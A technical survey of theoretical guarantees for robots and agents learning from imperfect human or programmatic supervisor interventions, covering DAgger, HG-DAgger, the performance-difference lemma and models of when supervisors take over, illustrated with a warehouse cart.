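# Theoretical guarantees for learning from imperfect expert interventions

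## The learner, the supervisor and the three kinds of guarantee

In learning from interventions, a machine, called the learner, is trained by attempting a task while a supervisor watches. The supervisor is often a person with a joystick but can be a program. At any moment, the supervisor can intervene by stopping the learner or replacing its action. Engineers use the method mainly for robots and vehicles, because a learner exploring on its own may break things and because it is hard to write a good numerical score for a physical task.

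Much of the literature calls the supervisor "the expert", and many theorems assume that the supervisor's actions are near-perfect. Few people who steer a robot arm by remote control are that good, so the theory is largely about which guarantees still hold when the supervisor is flawed, and how much each flaw weakens them.

The question matters in practice because robot training now relies heavily on takeovers. *UniIntervene++* (2026) reviews several earlier systems. In HG-DAgger, an early one, the supervisor decides when to take the controls. Sirius treats a takeover as a correction and also as evidence of how far the human trusted the robot, and it reweights the recorded data accordingly. HIL-SERL stores the human's corrective moves twice, once with the demonstrations and once with the robot's own experience. In the UniIntervene++ system, a second learned program, which can have the same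 faults as a human supervisor, decides when to intervene, what corrective action to take and when to return control, while a person remains available as a backup.

### The warehouse cart

For example, a cart might carry boxes from the shelves to a loading dock while a worker walks behind it with a remote control. The usual mathematical model for such a task is the Markov decision process. The definitions below follow the textbook draft *Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2022).

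The state s is everything that affects what happens next: the cart's position, speed and load, and the people nearby. The action a is a steering and speed command, which the cart issues ten times a second. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. After every step the cart receives a reward r(s, a) between 0 and 1, near 1 when it makes good progress and 0 when it stands idle or blocks an aisle. In many methods the learner never sees the reward, so it may exist only in the analysis.

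The discount γ makes later rewards count for less by giving the reward at step t a weight of γ^t. For the cart, γ = 0.99, so the weights add up to 1/(1−γ) = 100. This sum is called the effective horizon and is roughly the number of steps that count, which for the cart is ten seconds of driving. No policy can collect a total discounted reward of more than 100.

Four quantities describe how good a policy is:

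- The return J(π) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from the start of a run. The worker's own driving has return 70. The best possible return is 90, because even a perfect cart must slow down for corners and people.
- The value V_π(s) is the same sum starting from state s.
- The Q-function Q_π(s, a) is the expected sum if the cart takes action a now and follows π afterwards.
- The advantage A_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s) is the gain or loss from taking a once and then returning to π, compared with following π throughout. Averaged over π's own actions it is zero. For an optimal policy no action has a positive advantage.

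The last definition is the state-visit distribution, d_π(s) = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s), which is the discounted share of time that π spends in state s. The return equals 100 times the average reward under this distribution, so a return of 70 means the worker averages a reward of 0.7 per step.

During training, the learner and the supervisor share control. In *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023) write the resulting shared policy, which they call the behaviour policy, as a mixture. An intervention rule T(s) equals 1 in states where the supervisor takes control and 0 elsewhere, and the shared policy is T(s) times the supervisor's policy plus (1 − T(s)) times the learner's. The shared policy generates the training data, but only the learner's policy remains once the supervisor is gone, and a theorem about one need not hold for the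 other.

### Return, data and harm

Researchers prove guarantees about three different quantities. The most obvious is the return of the learned policy, which people usually express through the suboptimality gap, the best policy's return minus the learned policy's. A cart with a return of 65 has a gap of 25, even though its return is only 5 below the worker's.

A guarantee can also concern the amount of data. Sample complexity is the amount of data that is enough to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability, for example enough corrections to bring the cart within 5 of the worker with probability 95%. Agarwal and colleagues distinguish it from regret, which is the total loss over training compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight. A cart that drives badly for 9,000 runs and well afterwards may have acceptable sample complexity but very high regret. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011),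 in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, call an algorithm no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero as training continues.

Another kind of guarantee concerns harm along the way. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) assigns a cost of 1 when the system enters an unsafe state, such as a robot's fall, and treats the failure as permanent. The expected discounted sum of this cost is a discounted probability of failure, so harm can be analysed with the same mathematics as return, using a different reward. The paper's guarantees cover both training with the intervention mechanism switched on and deployment without it. This distinction matters for the cart because training may be safe if the worker rescues it every time, even though the learner alone is dangerous.

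Every guarantee about return also needs a policy to compare against. Suppose a theorem guarantees that the learned policy's return is within 5 of the comparison policy's. If the comparison is with the supervisor, whose return is 70, the cart is guaranteed at least 65. If it is with the optimal policy, whose return is 90, the cart is guaranteed at least 85. The comparison can also be with the best policy in a class, meaning the best that the learner's design can express. If the cart's controller uses only a front camera, and the best controller of that type scores 80, the cart is guaranteed at least 75.

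Xue and colleagues compare the shared policy with the supervisor. Ross and colleagues use a class of policies as the comparison, and judge its best member by how well it imitates the supervisor. If no policy in the class imitates the supervisor well, an error remains that more data cannot remove. Wagener and colleagues allow any comparison policy, including the optimal one, but their bound loosens as that policy becomes more likely to trigger an intervention itself.

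A bound that every policy satisfies is called vacuous, because it is true but useless. For example, no policy for the cart scores below 0, so a theorem that puts the learner's score within 70 of the supervisor's holds for every policy, including one that never moves. Vacuous bounds are easy to produce when the effective horizon is 100.

### Four ways of being imperfect

"Imperfect supervisor" covers at least four separate faults, and a theorem that tolerates one of them may fail under another.

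Poor acting skill means that the supervisor performs the task badly. In the cart example, this accounts for the whole gap between 70 and 90. *Q-OIL* (2026), a paper on learning from human takeovers, isolates this fault by sorting supervising policies into tiers by their success rates on three robot manipulation tasks. The lowest tier succeeded 42%, 44% and 58% of the time. With perfect supervisors, methods that imitate the corrections were competitive. As the supervisors got worse, the rival methods degraded, while the method under test still performed best because it depends less on the quality of the corrections. These experiments cover only three tasks and give no bound.

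Poor judgement means that the supervisor cannot tell good learner actions from bad ones. The worker may grab the controls when the cart takes a sensible short cut, or let it speed towards a blind corner. A supervisor can judge well without being skilled at the task. Xue and colleagues point out that Usain Bolt's coach need not outrun him. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) model the supervisor with one policy for acting and a separate value function for judging whether the robot is doing well, and the acting policy may be far worse than the judgement. They argue that for many problems a mistake is easier to detect than to correct optimally. This is plausible for driving a cart, but less obviously true where a bad action looks harmless until much later.

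An inconsistent supervisor knows when to intervene but does so only some of the time. Luo and colleagues have the supervisor step in with a fixed probability q when the learner's action is bad enough, and q is typically 0.95 in their experiments. At that value, the worker randomly lets through, on average, one in twenty of the cart's bad actions.

Supervisors sometimes intervene too late. Luo and colleagues describe a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. The braking is a poor example to learn from, because the car should have avoided the situation. Delay also doesn't fit the usual mathematical model of the supervisor. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), for example, models the supervisor as a function that assigns a probability of intervention to each state and action. A worker who needs half a second to respond reacts to what the cart did five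 steps ago, and a function of only the current state and action can't describe this. The paper includes human reaction delay in its experiments but not in its theory.

### The performance-difference lemma

Nearly all the bounds on return in this field start from one identity, which Kakade and Langford (2002) proved in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. It turns statements about single actions into statements about whole returns.

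Take two policies, π and π′, that start in the same state s₀. Imagine a hybrid that takes its first action from π and follows π′ ever after. The hybrid differs from π′ only in the first action, so it beats π′ by the average of A_π′(s₀, a₀). It differs from π only from the next state s₁ onwards. Together:

V_π(s₀) − V_π′(s₀) = E A_π′(s₀, a₀) + γ E ( V_π(s₁) − V_π′(s₁) )

Here E is the average over the actions of π and the states that follow. The last bracket is the original difference, one step later. The lecture note *Performance Difference Lemma* applies the same expansion to it again and again. Each round adds one more advantage with one more factor of γ, and the leftover term shrinks towards nothing (for the cart, below 0.005 after 1,000 rounds). What remains is a discounted sum of advantages along the path of π. By the definition of the state-visit distribution, that sum is:

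J(π) − J(π′) = 1/(1−γ) × the average of A_π′(s, a), with s drawn from d_π and a from π

This is an exact equality that holds for any two policies. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) states a version that sums over the steps directly, and credits Howard (1960) alongside Kakade and Langford.

For the worker and the optimal policy, the difference in return is −20 and the factor is 100, so the worker's actions have an average advantage of −0.2 per step under the optimal value function.

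The same step makes many later proofs short. Suppose the worker intervenes whenever the cart's proposed action would lose more than 0.05 of value, by the worker's own value function. The average advantage is then zero in steps where the worker acts and at least −0.05 in steps where the cart acts. The shared policy therefore returns at least 70 − 100 × 0.05 = 65, and Xue and colleagues prove their lower bound this way. Wagener and colleagues replace the reward with the cost of unsafe states. If the learner may take only actions no more dangerous than the backup policy's, the shared policy is no more dangerous overall. They also state the lemma with an arbitrary function in place of V_π′, which is useful when the supervisor's value function is only an estimate.

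The lemma averages the advantages of π′ over the states that π visits. This causes most of the difficulties later, and Kakade and Langford call the resulting problem a measure mismatch. A learner can check its actions only in the states it reaches, but its gap to the optimal policy depends on the states that the optimal policy reaches. Suppose that no change of actions would gain the cart more than 0.05 on average over its own states. Kakade and Langford's bound on the gap is then 5 times the largest ratio between the optimal policy's share of time in a state and the cart's. If the optimal policy spends ten times as much of its time in some narrow aisle as the cart does, the bound grows to 50.

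### Compounding error

The mismatch is at its worst in plain imitation. The worker drives, the cart records, and a program fits a policy to the recordings. Let ρ be the disagreement rate, the share of states on the worker's routes in which the fitted policy and the worker choose different actions, and assume for simplicity that neither randomises. Put the worker in the place of π and the cart in the place of π′. Where they agree the advantage is zero, and where they disagree it is at most 100, since values lie between 0 and 100. So:

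J(worker) − J(cart) ≤ ρ/(1−γ)²

If the cart copies the worker correctly in 99 states out of 100, then ρ = 0.01 and the bound is 100, which is vacuous. Even with ρ = 0.001, the bound allows a loss of 10. The square appears because one wrong action can take the cart somewhere the worker never went, where the recordings give no guidance and the cart makes further mistakes.

Ross and colleagues give the same result for tasks of T steps, where an error rate of ε on the expert's states can add T²ε to the total loss, and they note that the bound is tight. They cite the example of a program that predicts a sequence from its own previous output. By the formula they quote, an error rate of 1% over 100 steps produces about 29 mistakes, whereas multiplying the rate by the number of steps gives one.

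The squared horizon also increases the amount of data needed. Agarwal and colleagues show that with M recorded state-action pairs, and a finite class of candidate policies that contains the expert's, the gap to the expert is at most 3/(1−γ)² × √(ln(N/p)/M), where N is the number of candidates and p is the probability that the bound fails. For the cart, with a million candidates and p = 0.05, guaranteeing a gap of at most 5 requires about 600 million pairs, or nearly two years of continuous driving. This is a worst-case figure, and real systems usually need far less data, but it shows how quickly the guarantee weakens as the horizon grows.

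The lemma also holds with the roles exchanged, so that the average runs over the cart's own states and the advantages are the worker's. If ρ is the disagreement rate over those states and u is the recovery cost, the most that one wrong action can lose if the worker drives from then on, the loss is at most uρ/(1−γ). With ρ = 0.01 and u = 5, the loss is at most 5, so the cart reaches at least 65. This bound is the mathematical reason to let the learner act under supervision, and the DAgger algorithm of Ross and colleagues uses it by collecting the expert's actions in states the learner visits.

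The improvement depends entirely on u. If a wrong turn only delays the cart by a few seconds, u is small. If it sends the cart off the edge of the loading dock, the worker cannot recover, u may be 70, and the bound is vacuous again. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) accounts for this by scoring a switched policy, which follows the learner up to the handover and the expert afterwards, so a learner that hands over in a hopeless position scores badly. A score that stops at the handover would not penalize this, because it requires only that the learner keep pace with the expert until then, which is possible even for a cart about to go off the edge.

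## Stating when the supervisor intervenes

The recovery cost u depends on how far the supervisor lets the learner go before taking over, so a guarantee needs an exact condition for intervention. This condition also determines what the learner can infer from a quiet step (one without an intervention). Below, π_L is the learner's policy, π_S is the policy the supervisor follows, and τ is the tolerance.

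### Four rules

The simplest supervisor intervenes when the learner would act differently. Xue and colleagues write this as

T(s) = 1 if the average of ln π_L(a|s), with a drawn from π_S, is below a threshold b, and 0 otherwise

The average is high when the learner is likely to choose what the supervisor would choose. Suppose the worker would always brake in some state and b = ln 0.1, about −2.3. The worker then takes over if the cart would brake with probability below 10%. (The paper asks for a positive threshold. With a finite set of actions, which it also assumes, the logarithm never exceeds 0 and the supervisor would intervene at every step, so b has to be negative.)

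Under this rule, a step without an intervention shows that the learner already behaves much as the supervisor would in that state. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* describes the extreme case, in which any departure from a deterministic optimal policy triggers an intervention, so the learner can avoid interventions only by following that policy. The same holds for a mediocre deterministic supervisor, in which case the learner must follow the mediocre policy to avoid interventions.

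Xue and colleagues illustrate the problem with a car behind a slow vehicle. The learner wants to overtake and the cautious teacher wants to stay behind. Their actions differ, so the teacher takes over, and the car never overtakes however often the learner tries. The paper's alternative is to compare values:

T(s) = 1 if V_πS(s) − (average of Q_πS(s, a), with a drawn from π_L) > τ, and 0 otherwise

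The teacher now lets the car pull out if this loses little value by the teacher's own estimate, even if the teacher sees no benefit in overtaking. Q_πS assumes that the teacher drives again from the next step on, so the test is only whether the next small steering command does much harm. If the cart is behind a slow pallet truck, where the worker's value is 60, and edging out scores 59.97, the loss of 0.03 is within a tolerance of 0.05. Steering into a shelf might score 40, which would fail the test. In a driving simulator, the car followed the slow vehicle under the first rule and overtook it under the value rule. The teacher's share of control also fell quickly under the value rule, while it stayed high for an earlier method that compares actions.

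When the supervisor doesn't intervene under the value rule, it estimates that the learner's behaviour in that state loses at most τ on average. The learner doesn't find out what the supervisor would have done, and an action nearly as good as the supervisor's may still be far from the best. A low average loss can also include rare bad actions. If the cart acts sensibly 99 times in 100 and otherwise does something that loses 4, the average loss is 0.04 and the worker lets it continue.

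The value function is an estimate and may be wrong in unfamiliar states. Xue and colleagues therefore train several copies from different starting points, and the teacher also takes over when the copies disagree too much about the learner's action. The method requires a numerical reward, which they list as a limitation.

Wagener and colleagues look only at danger. Let F(s, a) be the estimated discounted probability of failure if the learner takes action a and a backup policy drives afterwards, and let F(s, π_S) be the average over the backup's own actions. The supervisor intervenes on a proposed action a if

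F(s, a) − F(s, π_S) > τ

Here τ is a probability. If handing over to the worker now leaves a 1% chance of an accident and the cart's proposed turn leaves 4%, the worker intervenes when τ = 0.02. The test applies to the single action the learner has drawn, so averaging over actions doesn't hide a rare bad one.

Because the rule uses a difference in failure probabilities, it does not fire when the backup is almost certain to fail anyway. If the cart is already skidding towards the edge of the loading dock and the worker's braking would fail with probability 0.99, no action can be more than 0.01 worse. Wagener and colleagues intend the rule to work this way, because the backup is useless there and the learner may as well explore. A rule based on the failure probability itself would keep blocking the learner for no benefit.

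F may be inaccurate, but it has to err on the side of caution. F(s, a) plus a slack σ must be at least the immediate cost of failure plus γ times the average of F at the next state, with the backup acting. Rules with σ = 0 are called admissible. The true failure probability of any existing driving policy satisfies the condition. If the engineer has only a rough estimate, each extra step of planning ahead multiplies σ by γ, so the cart would need to plan about 69 steps (seven seconds) ahead to halve it. Replacing an admissible F with an estimate that is off by up to 0.01 adds at most about 0.02 to σ.

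A further condition applies when the backup can do something the learner cannot, such as use a kill switch. In every reachable state where the rule can block an action, the learner must have another action that the rule allows. Otherwise the learner cannot learn to avoid being stopped.

Here, a step without an intervention means that the action was at most τ more dangerous than handing over control immediately. It does not show progress, because a parked cart is also perfectly safe.

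In the most general rule, the supervisor only presses stop, and does so with probability φ(s, a) when the learner takes action a in state s. A value or danger test on a single action is the special case in which φ is always 0 or 1. Without knowing more about φ, the learner gets very little information from a step where the supervisor doesn't press stop. Even an action with φ(s, a) = 0 may be bad, because it may lead to a state where a later intervention is unavoidable, such as a dead-end aisle full of people.

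*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* measures how informative a stop signal is by the widest difference in true reward between two policies that both minimize interventions. Suppose the worker presses stop only when the cart moves fast near people. A careful cart with return 85 never triggers the signal, and neither does a cart that never moves, so the signal doesn't distinguish between policies whose returns differ by at least 85. In the paper's lunar lander simulation, where the stop signal penalized only fast descent near the ground, a learner trained only to avoid interventions stayed away from the ground.

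### Acting and judging as separate objects

In the value rule of Xue and colleagues one policy does both jobs, since the teacher's actions and the teacher's value function belong together. In the model of Luo and colleagues, where acting and judging are separate, let Q_J be the value function that the supervisor judges by. The supervisor intervenes

with probability q if Q_J(s, π_S(s)) > Q_J(s, π_L(s)) + τ, and with probability 1 − q otherwise

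Judgement and acting skill aren't completely separate, because the worker compares the cart's proposal with their own action rather than the best available one. Suppose the best available action scores 80 under Q_J and the cart's proposal scores 77. A worker whose own action would score 78 intervenes, but one whose action would score 76 does not. Less skilled workers therefore let more bad actions through, even with perfect judgement.

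The reliability q also determines how often the worker raises a false alarm. At q = 0.95 the worker interrupts one good step in twenty, which at ten steps a second means about one needless takeover every two seconds. If 5% of the cart's steps are bad, half of all interventions are mistaken. If the cart improves until only 1% of its steps are bad, about five in six interventions are mistaken. The signal therefore gets noisier as the learner improves, even though the supervisor hasn't changed. An engineer with real data would do better to estimate the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

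Luo and colleagues' theory requires q to be above one half. In their experiments, the learned policy depended heavily on the quality of the judge and got worse as the policy behind Q_J did.

The papers use different symbols for the same things:

| Quantity | Symbol here | Xue and colleagues | Luo and colleagues | Wagener and colleagues | *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
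| Learner's policy | π_L | π_s | π | π | π̂ |
| Supervisor's acting policy | π_S | π_t | π^exp | μ | none (stop only) |
| Function for judging | Q_J, or F for danger | Q^πt | Q^πref | Q̄ | Q* in the simulations |
| Tolerance | τ | ε | δ | η | B |
| Reliability | q | none | β | none | part of φ |
| Intervention rule | T or φ | T(s) | probability given s | set I | φ(s, a) |

The symbols β and δ have different meanings across the papers. In Luo and colleagues, β is the reliability and δ is a tolerance. In Xue and colleagues, β is the share of control that the teacher takes, weighted by how much the two policies differ. In Wagener and colleagues, δ is the permitted probability of failure.

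### Estimating the rule from logs

An engineer can look up a supervisor program's rule for intervening, but has to estimate a human supervisor's rule from a record of who was in control at each step.

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, start from something the rules above leave out. A person usually can't see the robot's next action before it happens, so the decision rests on a forecast. Let π̂ be the person's mental model, meaning what the person expects the robot to do, and let a be the action the person would take. The model is

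Pr(intervene | s, a) = Φ( Q(s, a) − (average of Q(s, a′), with a′ drawn from π̂) − c )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a smooth step from 0 to 1, and c is the effort of intervening. The cost c does the work of a tolerance with soft edges. With c = 1, a person who expects to gain 3 by taking over does so 98% of the time, one who expects to gain 1 does so half the time, and one who expects to gain nothing still does so 16% of the time.

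The person's own action is also random, with probability proportional to exp Q(s, a). This assumption makes the model usable without a reward. Under it, the difference in Q between two actions equals the difference in their log probabilities under the person's policy, so Q drops out of the formula:

Pr(intervene | s) = average over a from π_S of Φ( (average over a′ from π̂ of ln π_S(a|s) − ln π_S(a′|s)) − c )

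Korkmaz and Bıyık fit a neural network to each of the two remaining unknown policies, π_S and the mental model. The log holds the state, the robot's action and any action the person took. For continuous actions, the training loss has two equally weighted terms. At every step, the first penalizes wrong predictions of whether the person intervened, and it trains both networks. The second penalizes assigning low probability to the person's corrections, and it trains only the network for π_S. They then use that network as the robot's policy and discard the mental model.

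Steps without an intervention are therefore data too, but they show only that the worker expected the cart to do well enough. They may be misleading if that forecast is wrong. The model assumes the forecast is accurate, which the paper lists as a limitation. The cost c is set by hand. It would be hard to infer from the frequency of interventions alone, because a worker who rarely intervenes may trust the cart or may just find the remote control awkward.

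In simulations of a lunar lander and three robot-arm tasks, MILE did best or tied for best on all four with one round of 15 attempts. The simulated supervisors intervened according to MILE's own model, so these results show only that the fitting works when the model is true. The tests with people are therefore more important. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's test on a real robot arm, which had to push an octagonal block through a matching hole, MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three attempts each, while the rival imitation methods struggled to improve. In a study with ten participants, who intervened about 30–40% of the time, the fitted model predicted interventions better than a neural network trained only to classify them, and better than always predicting "no intervention".

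*Q-OIL* disputes the idea that people react to the current state or action. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks, producing about 200,000 recorded steps. According to a well-trained reference value function, the robot's actions were about equally good just before interventions and at other times. Instead, people took over after the value had stalled or fallen for a while. In the fitted model, people intervene with one probability if V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k}) is below a threshold, and with another probability otherwise. The researchers chose k and the threshold by grid search and used one setting for all people and tasks.

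This result makes sense for robots that act many times a second. One bad steering command lasting a tenth of a second does the cart almost no harm if the worker drives from then on. Twenty in a row, each losing 0.02, lose about 0.4 in total, but a rule that compares each action's loss with τ = 0.05 never triggers an intervention.

On held-out data, the progress rule predicted 61% of the interventions that occurred, and 17.5% of the interventions it predicted were real. A rule based on the value of single actions scored 45% and 11.4% on these measures, and random guessing at the human rate scored 8.4% on both. The progress rule did best, but more than four in five of its predictions were still wrong. The protocol had participants intervene when they judged the robot unsuccessful or too slow to make progress, which may explain part of the finding.

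People supervising software are no easier to predict. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people working through 400 web tasks with an AI agent, and trained language models to predict from the history, the current page and the proposed action whether the person would step in. Their best model got 85.3% of steps right, the same as a rule that never predicts an intervention. A fairer measure is the F1 score for interventions, which combines the share of predicted interventions that occurred with the share of actual interventions that were predicted. The trained model scored 0.30, compared with 0 for the rule that never predicts an intervention and 0.26 for a rule that always does. The model's advantage was therefore small, and the 251 test steps contained only about 37 interventions.

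A complete supervisor model must also describe the corrections themselves. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) uses data from a study of 27 people to predict where an operator would send a mobile robot, with separate models for novices and experts.

### Choosing a rule and checking it

A more informative rule lets the learner conclude more from steps without an intervention, but does more harm if it is false. If an engineer assumes that the worker intervenes whenever the cart acts differently from how the worker would, but the worker steps in only when someone might get hurt, the learner will mistake its own clumsy driving in empty aisles for a good copy of the worker's. It is safer to start with the weakest rule that fits the supervisor's situation and adopt a stronger one only if the logs support it.

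The value rule is the natural choice when the supervisor is a program with its own value function, and it then holds by construction. The danger rule fits better when the supervisor is a safety driver told to prevent accidents. If the supervisor is a person with only a stop button, the bare signal φ is appropriate, but the learner also needs some other source of information about the task. Comparing actions makes sense when a task, such as docking with a charger, has one right way to do it and the supervisor knows that way.

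The engineer can check each choice against the logs. To test the action rule, the engineer can replay a sample of quiet steps and ask the worker what they would have done. If the answers often differ from what the cart did, the rule is wrong. To test the value rule, the engineer can compare the estimated loss of the learner's actions before interventions with the loss elsewhere, as in *Q-OIL*. If the two are similar, the worker is not judging single actions, and a window of a few seconds may fit better.

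A worker taking over from a cart standing idle in an empty aisle, where nothing could go wrong, counts against the danger rule, as does a worker taking over when braking can no longer help. Under the rule, workers never intervene in either situation.

Even φ(s, a) can be wrong, because it depends only on the current state and action. The engineer can check for this by comparing how often the worker intervenes in similar situations after a run of failures and after a run of successes. Guo and colleagues found that some users stopped the agent in advance on tasks they had to repeat because of earlier errors. A worker's reaction time also makes interventions depend on the past. Adding recent history to the state sometimes helps, as when Korkmaz and Bıyık added the previous three time steps in their simulated arm tasks. It will not help if the worker's aims change during the task. Some of Guo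 and colleagues' participants did not realise they cared about the brand of toothpaste until they saw the agent choosing one, and a fixed value function cannot describe that change.

Supervisors also differ. Guo and colleagues sorted their participants into four styles, from people who never intervened to people who took over late and kept control. Models trained on one style generally predicted that style best. The exception was the takeover group, which had only 11 interventions in 131 steps and was predicted better by a model trained on people who intervened more. With several workers on the warehouse floor, the engineer should fit a separate model to each worker where there is enough data, and pool workers' data where there are too few interventions.

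## Learning from the supervisor's corrective actions

A takeover marks a moment when something went wrong and shows the learner what to do instead. The simplest methods use only the corrective action. They treat each state and the action the supervisor chose there as a labeled example, and fit a policy to these examples by supervised learning. Ross and colleagues proved the main guarantee for this approach, and most later results rework their proof.

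### The DAgger guarantee, step by step

Their algorithm is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. In the first round, the worker drives the cart, and a program fits a policy to the recording. In each later round, the cart drives with its current policy, and the worker labels every state it reaches with the action they would have taken. The program adds these labels to the earlier ones and fits the next policy to all of them. After N rounds, the engineer keeps the policy that does best on validation runs.

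Let ℓ(s, π) be 1 if policy π chooses a different action from the worker in state s, and 0 otherwise. The loss for round i is

ℓ_i(π) = average of ℓ(s, π) over the states visited in round i

The states in round i come from π_i, the policy that drove. After the round, the program can score every candidate policy π on the same fixed set of states. For π_i, the loss ℓ_i(π_i) is its disagreement rate ρ over its own states, the quantity used in the recovery-cost bound. Nobody can minimise this rate directly, because changing the policy changes the states.

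The no-regret property gets round this problem. It states that

average of ℓ_i(π_i) over the N rounds ≤ ε_N + g_N

where ε_N is the average loss of the best single policy in the class, chosen in hindsight for all N rounds, and g_N is the average regret, which shrinks to zero as N grows. If the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with one clear minimum), fitting each policy to all the data so far makes g_N fall roughly as 1/N. The 0-or-1 loss isn't convex, so Ross and colleagues use a convex loss that is never smaller. The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, so for most modern robots the no-regret property is an assumption.

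The remaining steps are short. The smallest of N numbers is no larger than their average, so at least one of the N policies disagrees with the worker in at most a share ε_N + g_N of its own states. By the performance-difference lemma, each disagreement costs at most u, the recovery cost. For runs of T steps, then,

J(worker) − J(cart) ≤ uT(ε_N + g_N)

The corresponding bound for behaviour cloning, or plain imitation, is T²ρ, with ρ measured in the worker's states. With runs of 100 steps, a disagreement rate of 0.02 and u = 5, the bound for cloning is 100 × 100 × 0.02 = 200, which is vacuous because no return exceeds 100. The bound for DAgger is 5 × 100 × 0.02 = 10, so a cart trained by a worker with return 70 returns at least 60.

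The two rates of 0.02 refer to different states, and the cart's own states may be harder to label correctly or to fit. But with u = 5, DAgger's disagreement rate could be 20 times as high as cloning's before the two bounds were equal.

DAgger also lets the worker drive part of the time in the early rounds, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the data with useless states. In round i, the worker's action replaces the cart's at each step with probability β_i. The labels then come from states that the cart alone might not reach, which weakens the guarantee. Even at β_i = 0.01, the worker takes at least one step in 63% of 100-step runs. If β_i starts at 1 and halves every round, the penalty in the theorem adds at most about 17/N to the disagreement rate. This bound takes about 1,700 rounds to fall to 0.01, which could still lower the return by 5 points. This is a worst case, and in practice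 DAgger can work after far fewer rounds.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the track floats in space and the kart can fall off. Cloning didn't improve with more laps from the human driver, since the laps were nearly identical and seldom showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, at one lap per round, the kart no longer fell off. In a Super Mario game, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them, so its data contained no examples of getting unstuck.

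### The recovery cost

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, call u the recoverability parameter and define it as the largest loss over all states and actions. Ross and colleagues need the limit to hold only in states that the learned policy can reach. The bound is linear in T only if u does not grow with the length of the run. If some mistakes cannot be corrected, u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. With a disagreement rate of 0.02, the cart's guarantee becomes vacuous once u reaches 35.

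Recent analyses also depend on the recovery cost of a mistake. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025) applies the DAgger argument to a language model that revises a program over several turns. It assumes one-step recoverability, meaning that one good revision can repair whatever came before, so a bad turn reduces the achievable reward by at most 1. Like DAgger's, the resulting bound contains the error of the best policy in the class and the average regret. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) bounds the regret by a term for the recovery cost and another for the teacher's variance, which matters when the teacher is stochastic.

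A small u can also mean that the supervisor is bad. Suppose the supervisor always parks the cart, for a return of 0. No mistake can lower this return, so u = 0 and DAgger's bound on the gap between learner and supervisor is zero. The theorem still holds, but it only guarantees that the learner does at least as well as a parked cart.

### Is cloning really so much worse?

The quadratic bound made cloning seem unsuitable for long tasks, but Foster and colleagues showed that this was partly a result of how people had analysed it. The bound T²ρ is tight if only the per-step disagreement rate is known, but a recording of a whole run contains more information than this rate.

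Suppose the worker's policy is deterministic and belongs to the class. If the fitted policy agrees with the worker at every step of a run, it follows the same route and loses nothing. A run that contains a disagreement loses at most 100, so if 2% of the worker's runs contain one, the gap is at most 0.02 × 100 = 2. A disagreement rate of 2% per step is much worse, because most runs of 100 steps could then contain a disagreement.

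Cloning can control the whole-run error if it uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises the policy for assigning low probability to the expert's actions. Foster and colleagues prove that after n recorded runs the gap is at most R·ln N_c/n, up to constants, where R is the largest possible total reward and N_c is the number of candidate policies. Their bound for DAgger is uT·ln N_c/n. For the cart, R = 100 and uT = 500, so cloning has the smaller bound. They also prove that no interactive method can improve on this kind of cloning without further assumptions about the class of policies, even in easy environments. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the cloned policy's gap did not grow with the length of the task.

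The result has conditions. If the learner needs a separate policy for each time step, cloning's quadratic growth returns and interaction can help. If the expert's policy is stochastic, quadratic growth is unavoidable in general when rewards arrive at every step. Most importantly for a robot, the result assumes that the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy. This may not hold for a warehouse cart with a cheap camera and a small processor, and the case for collecting labels in the states the cart itself visits is strongest when it doesn't.

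### Labels only during takeovers

DAgger requires the worker to label every state the cart visits, which people find hard. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane et al., 2018) points out that people steer by watching the effect of their own actions. A worker whose joystick does nothing gets no such feedback, and if control keeps switching at random between worker and cart, the controls seem to lag. The worker then overcorrects, so the labels no longer show how the worker would drive.

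In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the worker decides when to take over, keeps uninterrupted control until the cart is safe, and then hands back control. The program records the worker's actions only during these stretches, where T(s) = 1 in the earlier notation, and adds them to an initial set of ordinary demonstrations.

Kelly and colleagues trained a car to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road, starting every method from the same 10,000 labels and adding up to 2,000 in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or behavioral cloning, measured by collisions and road departures. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, as the human's share of control fell. They suspect that perceived lag made the labels worse. They did not prove a regret bound for HG-DAgger, and they warn against using it where a human can't quickly spot and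 react to danger.

HG-DAgger lacks DAgger's connection between the loss and the return. DAgger's proof needs the disagreement rate over all the states the learner visits, but HG-DAgger's loss covers only states in which the supervisor was driving. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) show in *Expert Intervention Learning* that the regret bound does not stay the same under this change, contrary to what Luo and colleagues write. It still bounds the error during takeovers, but a policy can have no error there and perform arbitrarily badly at avoiding takeovers.

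They prove this with a small example, adapted here to the warehouse. At a junction, the cart can turn right into a wide aisle or left into a cramped one where every way out is slow. Whenever it turns left, the worker takes over and steers it out. A policy that always turns left and then copies the worker's steering perfectly has zero loss on the takeover labels. A policy that always turns right also has zero loss, because it never causes a takeover. The training loss therefore doesn't favor turning right, and the worker could have to keep rescuing a cart that always turns left.

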